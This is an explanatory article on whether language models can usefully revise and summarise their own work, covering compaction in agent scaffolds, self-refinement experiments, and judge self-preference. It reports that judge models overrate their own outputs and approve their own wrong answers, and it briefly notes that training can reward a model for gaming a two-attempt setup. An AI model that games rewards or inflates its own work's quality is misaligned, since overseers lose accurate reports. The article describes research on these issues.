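# Can a language model improve and summarise its own text? Self-summarisation compared with a separate summariser

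## What it means for a model to revise or summarise its own text

In self-refinement, a language model tries to improve a draft it wrote. In self-summarisation, a model partway through a long task summarises its work so far and continues from the summary instead of the full record. People often ask chatbots for revisions, but they usually don't see the summaries, which are made inside programs that let a model write software or do research for hours. In both cases, the model may be working from text that nobody else has checked, and it is an open question when the new text is better than the original, or even as good.

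### How a model produces text, and why it runs out of room

A large language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes which token is likely to come next. A program picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer sequence, so a reply grows one token at a time. The reply draws only on the model's numerical parameters, which were fixed in training, and on the input text, called the context. The context is the model's only memory of a conversation. *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a beginners' tutorial from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, explains that every turn therefore sends the whole conversation through the model again.

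A model's context window is the maximum amount of text it can take into account at one time, including its own reply. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists a million tokens, about three copies of *Moby-Dick*, for the company's current models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000 tokens for the model of that name.

Few users type that much, and most of the text comes from tools. An agent is a model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as search or a code runner. The scaffold is the program around it that runs those tools and selects the text the model receives. The model cannot open a file itself, so it writes a request, the scaffold opens the file, and the contents stay in the context for every later step. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* simulates a short session with the coding agent Claude Code, in which a user asks for a fix to a login bug. The scaffold loads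 7,850 tokens of instructions, notes and tool descriptions before the user's 45-token request. The agent then reads four files (6,900 tokens), searches the code (600) and runs the tests (1,200).

After some hours of this, the window is full and the next request fails. Scaffolds prevent this through compaction, which replaces the long working record with a shorter text from which the agent continues. Inspect, a testing program from the UK AI Security Institute, does this by default at 90% of the window, according to UK AISI's *Compaction*. Compacting early also helps because models tend to use a very full window less accurately.

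### The refinement loop

Call the task x, the model M, the first draft y0 and the feedback on that draft f. One round of refinement is then three calls to the model:

```
y0 = M(x)
f  = M(x, y0)
y1 = M(x, y0, f)
```

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) uses one model in all three roles of this loop and changes only the instructions between calls. In one example, x is a request for code that adds up the numbers from 1 to N. The draft y0 adds them one by one. The feedback f describes this as slow and suggests the formula N(N+1)/2, which y1 uses. For a further round, the scaffold appends the new draft and feedback to everything before. It stops after a set number of rounds or when the feedback is that no more changes are needed. *Self-Refine* keeps the old drafts in the context so that the model can avoid repeating its mistakes. However, a failed attempt left in the context may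 also make similar errors more likely in the next one, an effect known as contextual drag.

The model received no outside information in this loop. It had learned the formula in training but did not use it in y0. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) ask why a model that can correct its answer does not give the correct one at first. One possible reason is that the model wrote y0 token by token, with no finished draft to inspect, but has all of y0 in its context when it writes f. Experiments are needed to determine whether this helps much.

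Huang and colleagues point out that "self-correction" has been used for quite different procedures, because the feedback f can come from the model itself or from people, tools and other models. Here, self-refinement means that a model revises its own draft with no outside information about what is wrong with it. Guided refinement means that the model revises after someone or something else has identified what is wrong. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tests both. Each problem has a checklist of things a good answer must contain. In the self-refinement condition, f is empty and the model only gets the chance to revise. In the guided condition, f lists the items that the last answer missed. In an intermediate condition, the model gets part of the checklist and has to work out the rest.

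An outside check is any information the model did not produce itself, such as a test result, the original source or another judge's verdict. Suppose y1 had mistakenly used N(N−1)/2. The model might miss the error on rereading. Running the code for N = 100 would expose it regardless of how the model judged its own work, because the code would return 4,950 where the old loop returned 5,050.

### The compaction loop

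Here the input is the record h: everything the agent has received and written since it started on x. An ordinary step of work is a call M(x, h). Compaction puts a summariser S in between:

```
s    = S(h)
next = M(x, s)
```

The agent then continues from x and s, and a new record builds up after them. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example using OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The user asks it to fix a TypeError in main.py. The agent reads the file, finds the fault on line 42, patches it and runs the tests. The very long test output pushes the record over the limit, so the scaffold requests a summary. A usable summary might include the user's request to fix the TypeError in main.py, the patch to line 42, and the names of the two tests that still fail. Without the failing tests, the agent may stop with the bug half fixed, and without the patch,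 it may start the repair again.

Real summaries are longer. *Training Composer for longer horizons* (Cassano and Rush) includes one written by Composer, Cursor's coding model, while it was getting the game Doom to run on a simulated processor. The summary condenses more than 100,000 tokens to about 1,000, under headings for the goal, the work done, errors and their fixes, and file paths. In one line, Composer notes that the simulated machine numbers its system calls differently from real Linux, so the usual compiler setup would fail. Such a fact takes a lot of work to discover but can be recorded in a dozen words. Another heading, "What's still broken / to do for the next assistant", refers to the reader as another assistant, although Composer itself would continue the work.

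Scaffolds differ in what they keep alongside s. The agent in *CompactionRL* (2026) resumes from the summary and the last few turns, and the coding agent Pi keeps roughly the last 20,000 tokens word for word, according to Earendil's *How Compaction Works in Pi* (2026). Not all of them keep x. Inspect preserves the original task message, but in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), the summary replaces the user's first message along with everything else, so a rule in that message survives only if s restates it.

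On a long task, the context window fills again and the scaffold compacts it again. In *RECAP* (2026), the new summary, s2 = S(s1, h2), covers the old summary, s1, and the work done since, h2. When the model writes s2, its context includes s1 but not the first stretch of work.

Some scaffolds delete old tool outputs by a fixed rule before summarising. Tirmazi and colleagues call this kind of deletion selection, and distinguish it from generation, where a model writes new text. Both can lose information, but generation can also add sentences that have no basis in the record. Some compacted contexts are also unreadable to people. OpenAI's *Compaction* describes a service that returns an encrypted item, which nobody outside the company can compare with the record line by line.

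### Four meanings of "self"

The summary addressed to "the next assistant" points to a real ambiguity. When the same model picks up the work from a different text, it is not obvious how much of a "self" remains. Experiments on self-review and self-summarisation use at least four arrangements:

| Who does the second job | Reviewing a draft | Summarising a record |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same context | The model reviews its draft in the conversation that produced it | The scaffold inserts a request for a summary into the working conversation, as at Cursor |
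| Same model, fresh context | A new session receives the finished draft, with or without the original request | A separate request presents the record as a document to summarise |
| Different model, same family | A smaller Claude model reviews a larger one's draft | Claude Haiku 4.5 summarises for Claude Opus 4.6, as in Salle and colleagues |
| Unrelated model | GPT-5.4 reviews a draft by Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 summarises for GPT-5.4, also in Salle and colleagues |

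Self-summarisation covers the two arrangements in which the same model does the work and writes the summary. An external summariser is a different model, related or not, that writes the summary for the working model. Developers can sometimes choose between them with one setting. Inspect, for example, uses the working model to summarise unless the developer names another.

When a model reviews its own text, the result depends on the context as well as the model. In common experience, a model tends to approve what it has just written. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) hypothesises that this is because the instructions, earlier reasoning and compromises are still in the context and anchor its judgement. A fresh session with only the finished text removes that material. In the notation of Song's *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), the reviewer's findings then depend on the draft alone, P(findings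 | draft), rather than on both the draft and the transcript G that led to it, P(findings | draft, G).

A fresh context means something different for a summariser, which must still be given the transcript because that is the text it summarises. The main change is in the framing. In Pi, the model's assigned role changes from expert coder to "context summarization assistant". Results about fresh-context review therefore do not carry over to fresh-context summaries without further evidence.

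Comparisons between these arrangements rarely change only one thing. Using another company's reviewer changes the model family, but also the level of skill and often the instructions and material supplied. Song grants that none of the comparisons in that experiment isolates the effect of using a different model. Models from different developers may also make the same mistakes, because their training data may overlap. Self-summarisers also differ from one another, since some have been trained to summarise their own work and others are simply asked to do it. Cursor, for example, trains Composer with reinforcement learning, which makes a model's outputs more or less likely according to a reward, and it rewards Composer's summaries along with the rest of its work.

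### Source in view, source gone

The source is the original material for a draft or summary. When a model revises its summary of an article with the article still in the context, it can find a point it missed the first time. In *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness*, Candussio (2026) has a model answer a question from several passages, comment on its answer and then decide on a final one. In one version, all three stages include the full passages, so the model can use a sentence in the last stage that it overlooked in the first. In another version, a summary replaces the passages, so any sentence the summary leaves out is unavailable at all three stages.

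After compaction, the agent normally has only the summary to work from. Two records might produce the same summary even though the user forbade internet access in only one of them. However capable the model is, it cannot tell from the summary alone which record it came from, so it will treat the two cases alike and be wrong in one of them. Tirmazi and colleagues add that the summariser has to choose what to keep before the later questions arrive. They prove that compaction by summary is equivalent to a standard problem in communication theory, in which one party sends a single message of limited length and the other must answer a question the sender did not know in advance.

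*Beyond Compaction* (2026) observes that mistakes in the summary also cannot be detected from the compacted context alone. For example, if s gives the number of failed tests as two when it was three, no other line in s contradicts it.

Once a summary replaces an agent's history, the original text is gone from the model's input, but the scaffold usually keeps the full record on disk. It could in principle make a fresh summary from that record at every step. Agents carry the old summary forward instead because making a fresh one is slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that condensing 800,000 tokens of history to 100,000 with Claude Fable 5 would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes for each query.

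A model can sometimes retrieve text that is no longer in its context. A coding agent, for example, can reopen the files it has written. Salle and colleagues distinguish progress saved on disk, which is recoverable, from a rule that existed only in the conversation, which is not. One of their setups saves the whole conversation to a file before compaction and puts the file's location in the summary. Inspect can warn the model to write notes to files before the record is removed. The agent still needs a reason to look in these files, and a summary that leaves out a rule seldom indicates that one is missing.

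### What the author has, and what it may share with its mistakes

One advantage of letting the working model write its own summary is that it has all the work in its context, sometimes including reasoning that the scaffold would not pass to a separate summariser. A model that sees only the visible steps may record a decision without the reason for it. Self-summarisation can also take less computation, because a model that continues in the same context can reuse stored computations, whereas a different model has to process the whole record from the start.

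However, the author writes the second text with the same parameters as the first. If it misread an error message while working, it may well misread it again while summarising and state the mistake in s as a fact. Reviewing adds the risk of self-preference, where a judge model (a model asked to score texts or choose between them) rates its own text higher than the quality warrants. A separate model may be free of these particular faults, but it may also be weaker, have less information, or make mistakes of its own. Developers often pick one because it is cheap.

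The balance may differ between revising and summarising. A reviewer can find many faults in a draft by reading only the draft, but a summariser cannot report parts of the record it has not been given.

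## Whether a second draft is better than the first

When a model revises its own draft, it may fix a mistake or change something that was right. Early experiments on self-refinement gave conflicting impressions of which happens more often. Much of the conflict came from the choice of tasks, and some came from help given to the model that readers could easily miss.

### The first experiments

Madaan and colleagues ran their refinement loop on seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, for up to four rounds. Their prompts contained examples of good feedback, which pointed to a specific phrase and proposed a change. Some tasks had a computable score, such as the percentage of programs the model sped up. For the rest, human judges compared the drafts blind, or GPT-4 was used in place of human judges.

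Revising its own drafts helped GPT-4 most on tasks with many acceptable outputs. In dialogue, its revised replies won 74.6% of comparisons with its first replies. In a task that required a text using 20 to 30 given concepts, coverage rose from 15% to 45%. In mathematics, its score rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%, and GPT-3.5 solved 64.1% of the problems both before and after revision. The weak point was the feedback, as ChatGPT commented that everything looked good on 94% of the maths problems, although only 74.8% of its first answers were right. The gains in mathematics exceeded five points when an outside source identified the wrong answers.

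Generic feedback also helped less than specific feedback. When ChatGPT had to rewrite reviews so that they expressed the opposite sentiment, it scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none.

Huang and colleagues asked models questions with a single right answer, then had them review their answers and try again, for up to two rounds. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% and then to 89.0%. GPT-3.5 lost only about a point on GSM8K, but its accuracy on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test, fell from 75.8% to 38.1% in one round. The wrong options in CommonSenseQA often look relevant, so asking the model to find problems with its answer can push it towards one of them.

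In one GSM8K problem, Terry eats two yogurts a day, priced at four for $5. GPT-3.5 correctly calculated that 30 days of yogurt would cost $75, but after the instruction to "find problems with your answer", it reported a mistake in the calculation. That wording presupposes a problem, but GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy still fell from 91.5% to 88.0% after a neutral instruction that its answer might be correct or incorrect. It recovered only to 90.0% in the second round.

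Earlier papers had reported gains on these same tests, but their revision loops stopped as soon as the answer matched the answer key, so the model could not change a right answer to a wrong one. Under that rule, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. Learning that the first choice was wrong is also a large hint on a multiple-choice question.

Huang and colleagues also found a flaw in the 20-to-30-concept task. The requirement to include every concept was clear in the feedback step but not in the original prompt for the first draft. When they added it to the first prompt and ran GPT-3.5 again, the first drafts covered 81.8% of the concepts, compared with the 67.0% that Madaan and colleagues had reported after revision. Revising these better drafts lowered coverage to 75.1%. At least part of the original gain had therefore come from a clearer instruction.

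### Repairs and spoiled answers

A change in accuracy is the difference between the answers that revision repairs and the answers that it spoils. Let a(t) be the accuracy after t rounds. If each round repairs a share r of the wrong answers and spoils a share d of the right ones, then:

```
a(t+1) = a(t)(1 − d) + (1 − a(t)) r
```

The first term is the share of answers that were right and stay right, and the second is the share that were wrong and get repaired. Accuracy stops changing when losses equal repairs, a·d = (1 − a)·r, which happens at a = r/(r + d).

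A model that starts at 60% accuracy and corrects 10% of its wrong answers in each round can improve or get worse, depending on how many of its right answers it spoils. If it spoils 5% of them, accuracy after one round is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.61, and further rounds bring it towards 0.67. If it spoils 10%, accuracy falls to 0.58 after one round and approaches 0.5 with further rounds.

Revision therefore helps only while accuracy is below r/(r + d), and good first drafts leave less room for it. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, counted repairs and losses for 29 open-weight models, and two of the results show how much the starting point matters. Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, both repaired 35% of their wrong answers. The smaller model spoiled 19.1% of its right answers and the larger one only 5.4%. Yet the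 smaller model gained 25.5 points and the larger one lost 1.1. The larger model had started at 89%, slightly above its limit of 87%, while the smaller one had started at 17% with a limit of 65%. (A score of 17% is very low for Llama-3.1-8B on these problems, so the second pass may partly have made up for a poor first prompt or answer format.)

Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, a test of causal inference. Zhang also gave 11 models five different revision instructions for the same BoolQ answers. All five lowered average accuracy, and the neutral instruction lowered it least. More forceful requests to switch answers added more newly wrong answers than newly correct ones.

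Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, published the same formula in different notation and tested it on models such as GPT-4 Turbo, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B. They measured the two rates in one round, used them to predict accuracy in later rounds, and compared the predictions with five actual rounds. The predicted and actual curves are close, though the paper gives no overall error figure. With Llama3-8B they also artificially set the starting accuracy to values between 0% and 100%, and it converged to the same limit each time. The same model's accuracy on GSM8K fell towards a limit below its starting point when the prompt was "Are you sure?" The formula also explains the results that relied on an answer key, because the key sets d to zero, which makes the limit 100%.

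The prediction requires r and d to stay constant across rounds, which Yang and colleagues checked only for Llama3-8B. Their setup makes constant values more likely because the model sees only its latest answer. A scaffold that keeps every failed draft in the context changes the conditions each round. The model may also fix easy mistakes first, leaving harder ones for later rounds.

In *RefineBench*, Lee and colleagues found that the rates for DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, changed sharply between rounds. Between the first and second turns, the model spoiled about 6% of what had been right and fixed about 3% of what had been wrong. Between the second and third turns, the rates rose to about 43% and 14%. A forecast from the first round would have missed most of the later decline, so the formula is safer for describing one round than for predicting five.

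### RefineBench

Most of this evidence concerns short answers, while people more often ask for revisions of essays, explanations and plans. Lee and colleagues therefore collected 1,000 problems from 11 domains, including law, the humanities and mathematics. Their sources included essay questions from South Korean universities and the California bar exam. Each problem has a checklist of yes/no items, 9.9 on average, and GPT-4.1 judges whether an answer satisfies them. Six experts with doctorates reviewed a sample of 854 items and considered 96.1% appropriate.

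The test covered 34 models over five turns, counting the first answer as turn one. For the main score, an answer passes only if it satisfies every item on its checklist. The table gives the percentage of answers that passed.

| Model | First answer | Turn five, self-refinement | Turn five, guided refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 79.0 |
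| GPT-4.1 | 23.4 | 21.8 | 95.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 98.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 91.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 30.1 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest in self-refinement but gained only 1.8 points over its first answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained the most of any model, at 2.6 points. DeepSeek-R1 fell by 0.1 points, a figure presumably calculated from unrounded scores. With guidance, most of the larger models could fix nearly everything.

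This contrast needs a caveat because the same checklist items guide the revision and determine the score. Lee and colleagues wrote many of the checklists from reference answers, so an item may reveal part of the expected answer that even a careful writer might not guess.

In a further condition, the model received the whole checklist but was not told which items it had failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 75.8% by turn five, compared with 31.3% without the checklist. Much of its trouble in ordinary self-refinement therefore came from not knowing the criteria, and it could do much of the checking once it had them. When models received only half of the items, they dealt with those but still struggled with the rest.

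The gains also varied by subject, which the averages don't show. In law, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0 from self-refinement, but both gained little in mathematics and statistics. GPT-5 showed the opposite pattern. A bar-exam essay has to cover many legal issues, and a missing issue may be easier to notice on rereading than a faulty step in a calculation.

Claude Sonnet 4 gained only 0.8 points on RefineBench, but it improved over successive turns on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. *ThinkTwice* (Jiao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a frontier model's score on the same competition fell slightly after it was prompted to refine its answers. Each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so small changes in either direction mean little. As of December 2026, the RefineBench results are more than a year old, and newer models may find more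 of their own omissions.

### Why rereading can help at all

Without new information, a model can improve its draft only by making better use of what it already has. One explanation for such improvement is that checking can be easier than writing. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 may take many attempts, but confirming that 83 × 97 works takes one multiplication. Similarly, checking whether a paragraph contains 30 required words is easier than fitting them all in while writing it.

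How much this helps depends on the task. To check a step in a proof, a model may need the same understanding it lacked when it wrote the step. A fluent argument can also look right on a quick reading, as ChatGPT's approval of 94% of its own maths answers suggests.

The other explanation is that a first draft need not use everything the model knows. Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Over Resampling*, describe this with a simple model of random slips. Suppose the answer that the model is inclined to give is right with probability λ, but with probability h it slips to one of the other k − 1 possible answers. The accuracy of the first draft is then:

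```
λ(1 − h) + h(1 − λ)/(k − 1)
```

With λ = 0.7, h = 0.2 and five possible answers, this comes to 0.575. A slip turns a right answer into a wrong one more often than the reverse, so the draft is less accurate than the model could be. A second pass with fewer slips would recover some of the lost accuracy.

Huang and colleagues argue, by contrast, that if the first prompt is good, the first answer should already be about the best the model can give. A request for review adds text that contains no information about the problem and may bias the next answer. Both accounts can be true of different drafts. Revision can improve a hurried or badly prompted draft, but it is more likely to make a careful one worse than better.

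Self-refinement also seems to have limits. According to *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026), it mainly helps small reasoning models carry out solutions already within their reach. Expressions of doubt such as "wait" do not supply a missing fact or method. They are common in the reasoning of both small and larger models, but they improve the chances of success much more in larger ones.

### Spending the same computation on more first drafts

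A round of written feedback and revision takes two more calls to the model, which could instead produce two more first drafts. One natural alternative to revision is self-consistency, in which the model answers the same question several times independently and the scaffold picks the most frequent answer. A fair test gives both methods the same amount of computation.

Huang and colleagues found that a vote over three answers raised GPT-3.5's score on GSM8K from 76.7% to 82.5%. One round of review and revision, which also takes three calls, lowered the score of a slightly later version of the model from 75.9% to 75.1%. They also tested debate, in which several copies of a model read one another's answers and revise their own. Debate scored 83.0% with nine responses, compared with 88.2% for a plain vote over nine.

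*The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) found nearly the opposite with five newer open-weight models. It compared independent attempts with successive attempts that each built on the earlier ones, using the same token budget for both. The successive attempts did better in 43 of 45 comparisons on competition maths and graduate-level science, with one tie and one loss. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-235B scored 76.7% with six successive attempts and 30.0% with six independent ones.

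The design may explain part of this gap. Each attempt could use at most 4,096 tokens. If a problem needs 10,000 tokens of working, no independent attempt can finish it, but successive attempts can, because each continues from the one before. The successive attempts may therefore have done better partly by completing unfinished answers rather than correcting finished ones. The sequential method also took a vote across its drafts instead of using the last one.

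Refining answers before voting on them can make the vote more accurate. Bilal and colleagues had small models write eight answers to each problem, refine each answer for four rounds and then take a vote. On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 58.0%, against 29.4% for a vote over eight unrefined answers. The larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose only from 79.0% to 81.6%. Both methods vote over eight answers, but refinement takes more computation. Each round takes three calls per answer, so the full procedure uses 104 calls, while the plain vote uses eight.

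Most of the small model's gain did not depend on criticism either, since it still scored 55.6% without the critique step. The gain apparently came mostly from the extra rounds of continuing and rewriting the solution.

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) gives a theoretical condition for a related choice, between a vote over many attempts and one attempt with longer thinking. Longer thinking can't reduce the failure rate below some floor, which is 8% in the worked example. Voting also has a floor, because all the attempts share some mistakes. With a large enough budget, the method with the lower floor fails less often. In the example, voting did better when the correlation between failures was 0 or 0.2, and longer thinking did better at 0.5 and 0.8.

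A model's attempts at a problem resemble one another. Bilal and colleagues grouped solutions to AIME 2024 problems by meaning and found only about 2.5 distinct lines of reasoning among 32 attempts. Voting can even lower accuracy. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, more votes make the wrong answer almost certain to win. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) measures such losses prompt by prompt in small models, and cites earlier work in which extra votes improved accuracy on easy questions and reduced it on hard ones.

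Voting has a more basic limit for essays and summaries. Two good essays are rarely identical, so there is no most frequent answer to pick. A person or a model has to compare the drafts instead, and if the model that wrote them does this, its bias towards its own text may affect the choice.

### When to stop

Madaan and colleagues found that revision had diminishing returns. In the task with required concepts, average coverage rose from 29.0% to 40.3% in the first round, then to 46.7% and 49.7%. Later rounds did not always help in tasks with several criteria, because a revision could improve one and worsen another. They therefore had the model score its drafts so that it could return an earlier one. Keeping the highest-scoring draft is safer than keeping the last, provided the scores are reliable.

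*Reasoning Cache* (2026) adapts a more elaborate version of the loop for mathematical proofs. The model writes a pool of solutions and grades each one several times, with 0 for a major error, 0.5 for a minor one and 1 for a correct solution. It then revises the highest-scoring solutions using their harshest reviews. The loop ends when a solution's grades average 1 or the rounds run out. Repeated grading reduces the effect of one inaccurate review but cannot remove a mistake the model makes every time.

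In RefineBench, the models could decide when to stop revising. On average they stopped around the third or fourth turn, usually with checklist items still unsatisfied. Models that took more turns tended to score lower. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning became 69.7% shorter after the first turn. By the third turn, the model was mostly confirming that its existing answer was consistent and no longer looked for a different approach.

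Reasoning models also revise their answers in the reasoning they write before replying. *First Try Matters* (2025) compared the first candidate answer in that reasoning with the final answer for eight such models. Final accuracy depended mostly on whether the first candidate was right. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

Another option is to predict from the first answer whether revision would help. Zhang trained classifiers to do this, using signals such as the model's confidence in that answer. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, but revising selectively raised it to 86.0%. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but revising selectively produced none of that gain. Zhang describes these results as exploratory. A developer who has some questions with known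 answers can at least measure r and d on them before adding a revision step.

### Revising a summary

Chain of Density, a 2023 method by Adams and colleagues, applies the same loop to summaries. GPT-4 writes a deliberately sparse summary of a news article, then rewrites it several times at the same length, each time adding a few people, places or other specifics it had left out. Readers tended to prefer versions from the middle of the sequence to the densest ones. Because the length is fixed, the model must compress or remove something to make room for each addition, so a summary can lose good material just as a set of answers can.

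SummIt, also from 2023, used ChatGPT to write summaries and to evaluate them, and repeated the process until the evaluation was satisfactory. Its human evaluation suggested a risk of over-correction, in which the model keeps changing a summary that was already good.

In *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2025) prompted two models to refine their summaries of news articles from the XSum collection and measured the summaries' similarity to reference summaries. Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 31.6 to 36.0 and Qwen3-8B's from 36.3 to 50.2. However, a summary can resemble the reference more closely and still contain a false detail.

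In all of these studies, the article was still available during revision. An agent normally has only its summary after compaction, so the best time to revise the summary is before the scaffold removes the record.

### Training a model to revise

Prompting doesn't change r and d, but training might. SCoRe, which Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2024, used reinforcement learning on pairs of attempts at the same problem. A model trained this way can earn a good reward by improving its first answer and then repeating it, so SCoRe began with a stage that improved the second attempts while keeping the first close to the original model's. It later added a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one.

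Han and colleagues trained models to revise while still writing. Their reward compares an answer that includes such revisions with the model's average without them. A clear improvement scores 1, a clear decline scores −1, and a revision that makes no real difference scores −0.5, which discourages needless changes. Across ten test sets, Qwen2.5-7B's average rose from 55.9 to 61.7, while Qwen3-8B gained 8.2 points and used 41.6% fewer tokens. When the researchers merely prompted Qwen2.5-7B to work in the same way, its average fell to 40.2. SCoRe, which they included for comparison, lowered Qwen2.5-7B's average to 48.2 but raised Qwen3-8B's from 60.9 to 64.0, so the benefit of such training can depend heavily on the model.

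Jiao and colleagues used a simpler reward in 2026. They trained a model first to solve maths problems and then to refine its own solutions, rewarding only a correct final answer in both phases. Early in training most of the solutions are wrong, so the model mainly learns to repair them. Later, as more of them are right, it learns to leave correct ones intact.

On AIME, the trained Qwen3-4B scored 44.1% before refinement and 60.4% after it, while the untrained model went from 29.2% to 45.3%. Training raised both scores by about 15 points, but the gain from refining stayed at about 16. Each score is the chance that at least one of four answers is right, so it may not drop when refinement spoils some correct answers. In a separate test, the trained model was also the best at refining solutions written by other models, so training had improved more than its first drafts.

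*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) puts more of the training into checking. It trains a verifier to find faults in mathematical proofs, then trains the model that writes the proofs to find and fix faults in its own work before submitting it. It also adds a check on the verifier so that it reports fewer faults that do not exist. GPT-3.5 had replaced its correct answer about the yogurts with a wrong one after reporting such a fault, and a model that reports fewer of them has less reason to change a correct answer.

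## How a model judges its own text

A model has to decide what is wrong with its own draft before it can revise it. If it rates the draft too highly, it will leave faults in place or accept changes that don't help. ChatGPT made this mistake when it approved nearly all of its own maths answers, but it might have approved another author's wrong answers just as often.

Self-preference is a narrower fault, in which a judge model overrates its own text in particular. To demonstrate it, an experimenter needs a measure of quality independent of the judge and a comparison with how the judge treats text by others. Studies of self-preference disagree a good deal, mostly because they measure quality and make this comparison in different ways.

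### Recognising and preferring one's own summaries

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles and then judge the summaries. Most later work starts from this experiment, though all three models are now several generations old.

The articles came from two collections, XSum and CNN/DailyMail, which pair each article with a human-written summary. In the main test, the researchers gave the judge two unlabelled summaries of one article, its own and one by another model or a person. They asked it in separate prompts which summary was better and which one it had written. They asked each question with the summaries in both orders and averaged the judge's confidence, because models often favour an option for its position. Swapping the order reversed GPT-4's choice in 25% of pairs and Llama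 2's in 89%.

GPT-4 identified its own summary with 73.5% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 all showed the strongest preference for their own summaries when the alternative was written by a human. To check whether quality justified these preferences, people made 900 comparisons between the models' summaries. They preferred GPT-4's summaries to GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and to Llama 2's 63% of the time, while GPT-4 favoured its own by a much wider margin.

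Panickssery and colleagues suspected that the models preferred their own text because they recognised it. To test this, they fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 articles to pick out their own summaries, which both then did with more than 90% accuracy. The better a fine-tuned model recognised its own summaries, the more it preferred them. This relationship was nearly linear and held even on the news collection that the model had not trained on.

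The researchers also checked for other explanations. They fine-tuned the models on unrelated properties of the summaries, such as length, number of vowels and readability, and these models fell on the same line. They then tested whether fine-tuning had improved the models' writing, which would have justified a stronger preference. Judges gave the new summaries an average preference of 0.46 over the old ones, slightly below the neutral 0.5, so better writing did not explain the stronger preference.

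This is good evidence that recognition and preference go together, but weaker evidence that one causes the other, because both tests ask the model to choose between two summaries, and fine-tuning made the models more confident in their choices generally. Recognition was also fragile. When GPT-4 saw a single summary and was asked whether it had written it, it nearly always answered no, even for its own summaries. Swapping the author labels gave more direct evidence, but the results were mixed. On XSum, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred the summary that was wrongly labelled as theirs. The swap made no clear difference on CNN/DailyMail, or for Llama 2 on either collection.

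### Self-preference or guesswork

A good writer should often prefer its own text, so counting a judge's votes for itself is not enough. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, write the bias as the difference between two kinds of mistake. The judge compares its own answer with a reference answer from another model, and an answer key or a panel of other judges determines which is really better. Then:

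```
Bias = (1 − Acc) × ILSP − Acc × (1 − LSP)
```

- Acc (accuracy) is the share of questions on which the judge's own answer is the better one.
- ILSP (illegitimate self-preference) is the average probability that the judge votes for its own answer when that answer is worse.
- LSP (legitimate self-preference) is the average probability that it votes for its own answer when that answer is better.

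The first product is the share of questions on which the judge votes for its own worse answer, and the second is the share on which it votes against its own better answer. For example, a judge with Acc = 0.6, ILSP = 0.3 and LSP = 0.9 has the better answer on 60 out of 100 questions and votes for itself on 54 of those. It also votes for 12 of its 40 worse answers. In total it votes for itself 66 times, although its answer is better only 60 times, so its bias is 0.4 × 0.3 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06.

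A judge whose votes don't depend on authorship can also get a positive score. Suppose a weak model has the better answer on only 30% of questions and votes at random, so that ILSP and LSP are both 0.5. Its bias is 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.2, more than three times the figure in the first example. A model that got a question wrong often can't tell which of two answers is right, so some of its votes for its own wrong answers will be guesses.

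Roytburg and colleagues therefore added a control. They took the questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than the reference, and replaced that answer with another model's answer that was also worse than the reference. Guessing should affect both votes equally, so the difference between them is the part that depends on authorship:

```
excess = P(vote for own worse answer) − P(vote for another model's worse answer)
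```

They reran the set-ups of four earlier studies in this way, using 37,448 comparisons and mostly models from 2023 and 2024. On average, the judges' uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original method would have measured. About half of the findings were no longer statistically significant. The table gives some of the results, in percentage points.

| Judge | Task | Votes for own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
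|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge test) | 35.5 | 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MMLU | 62.0 | 19.3 |
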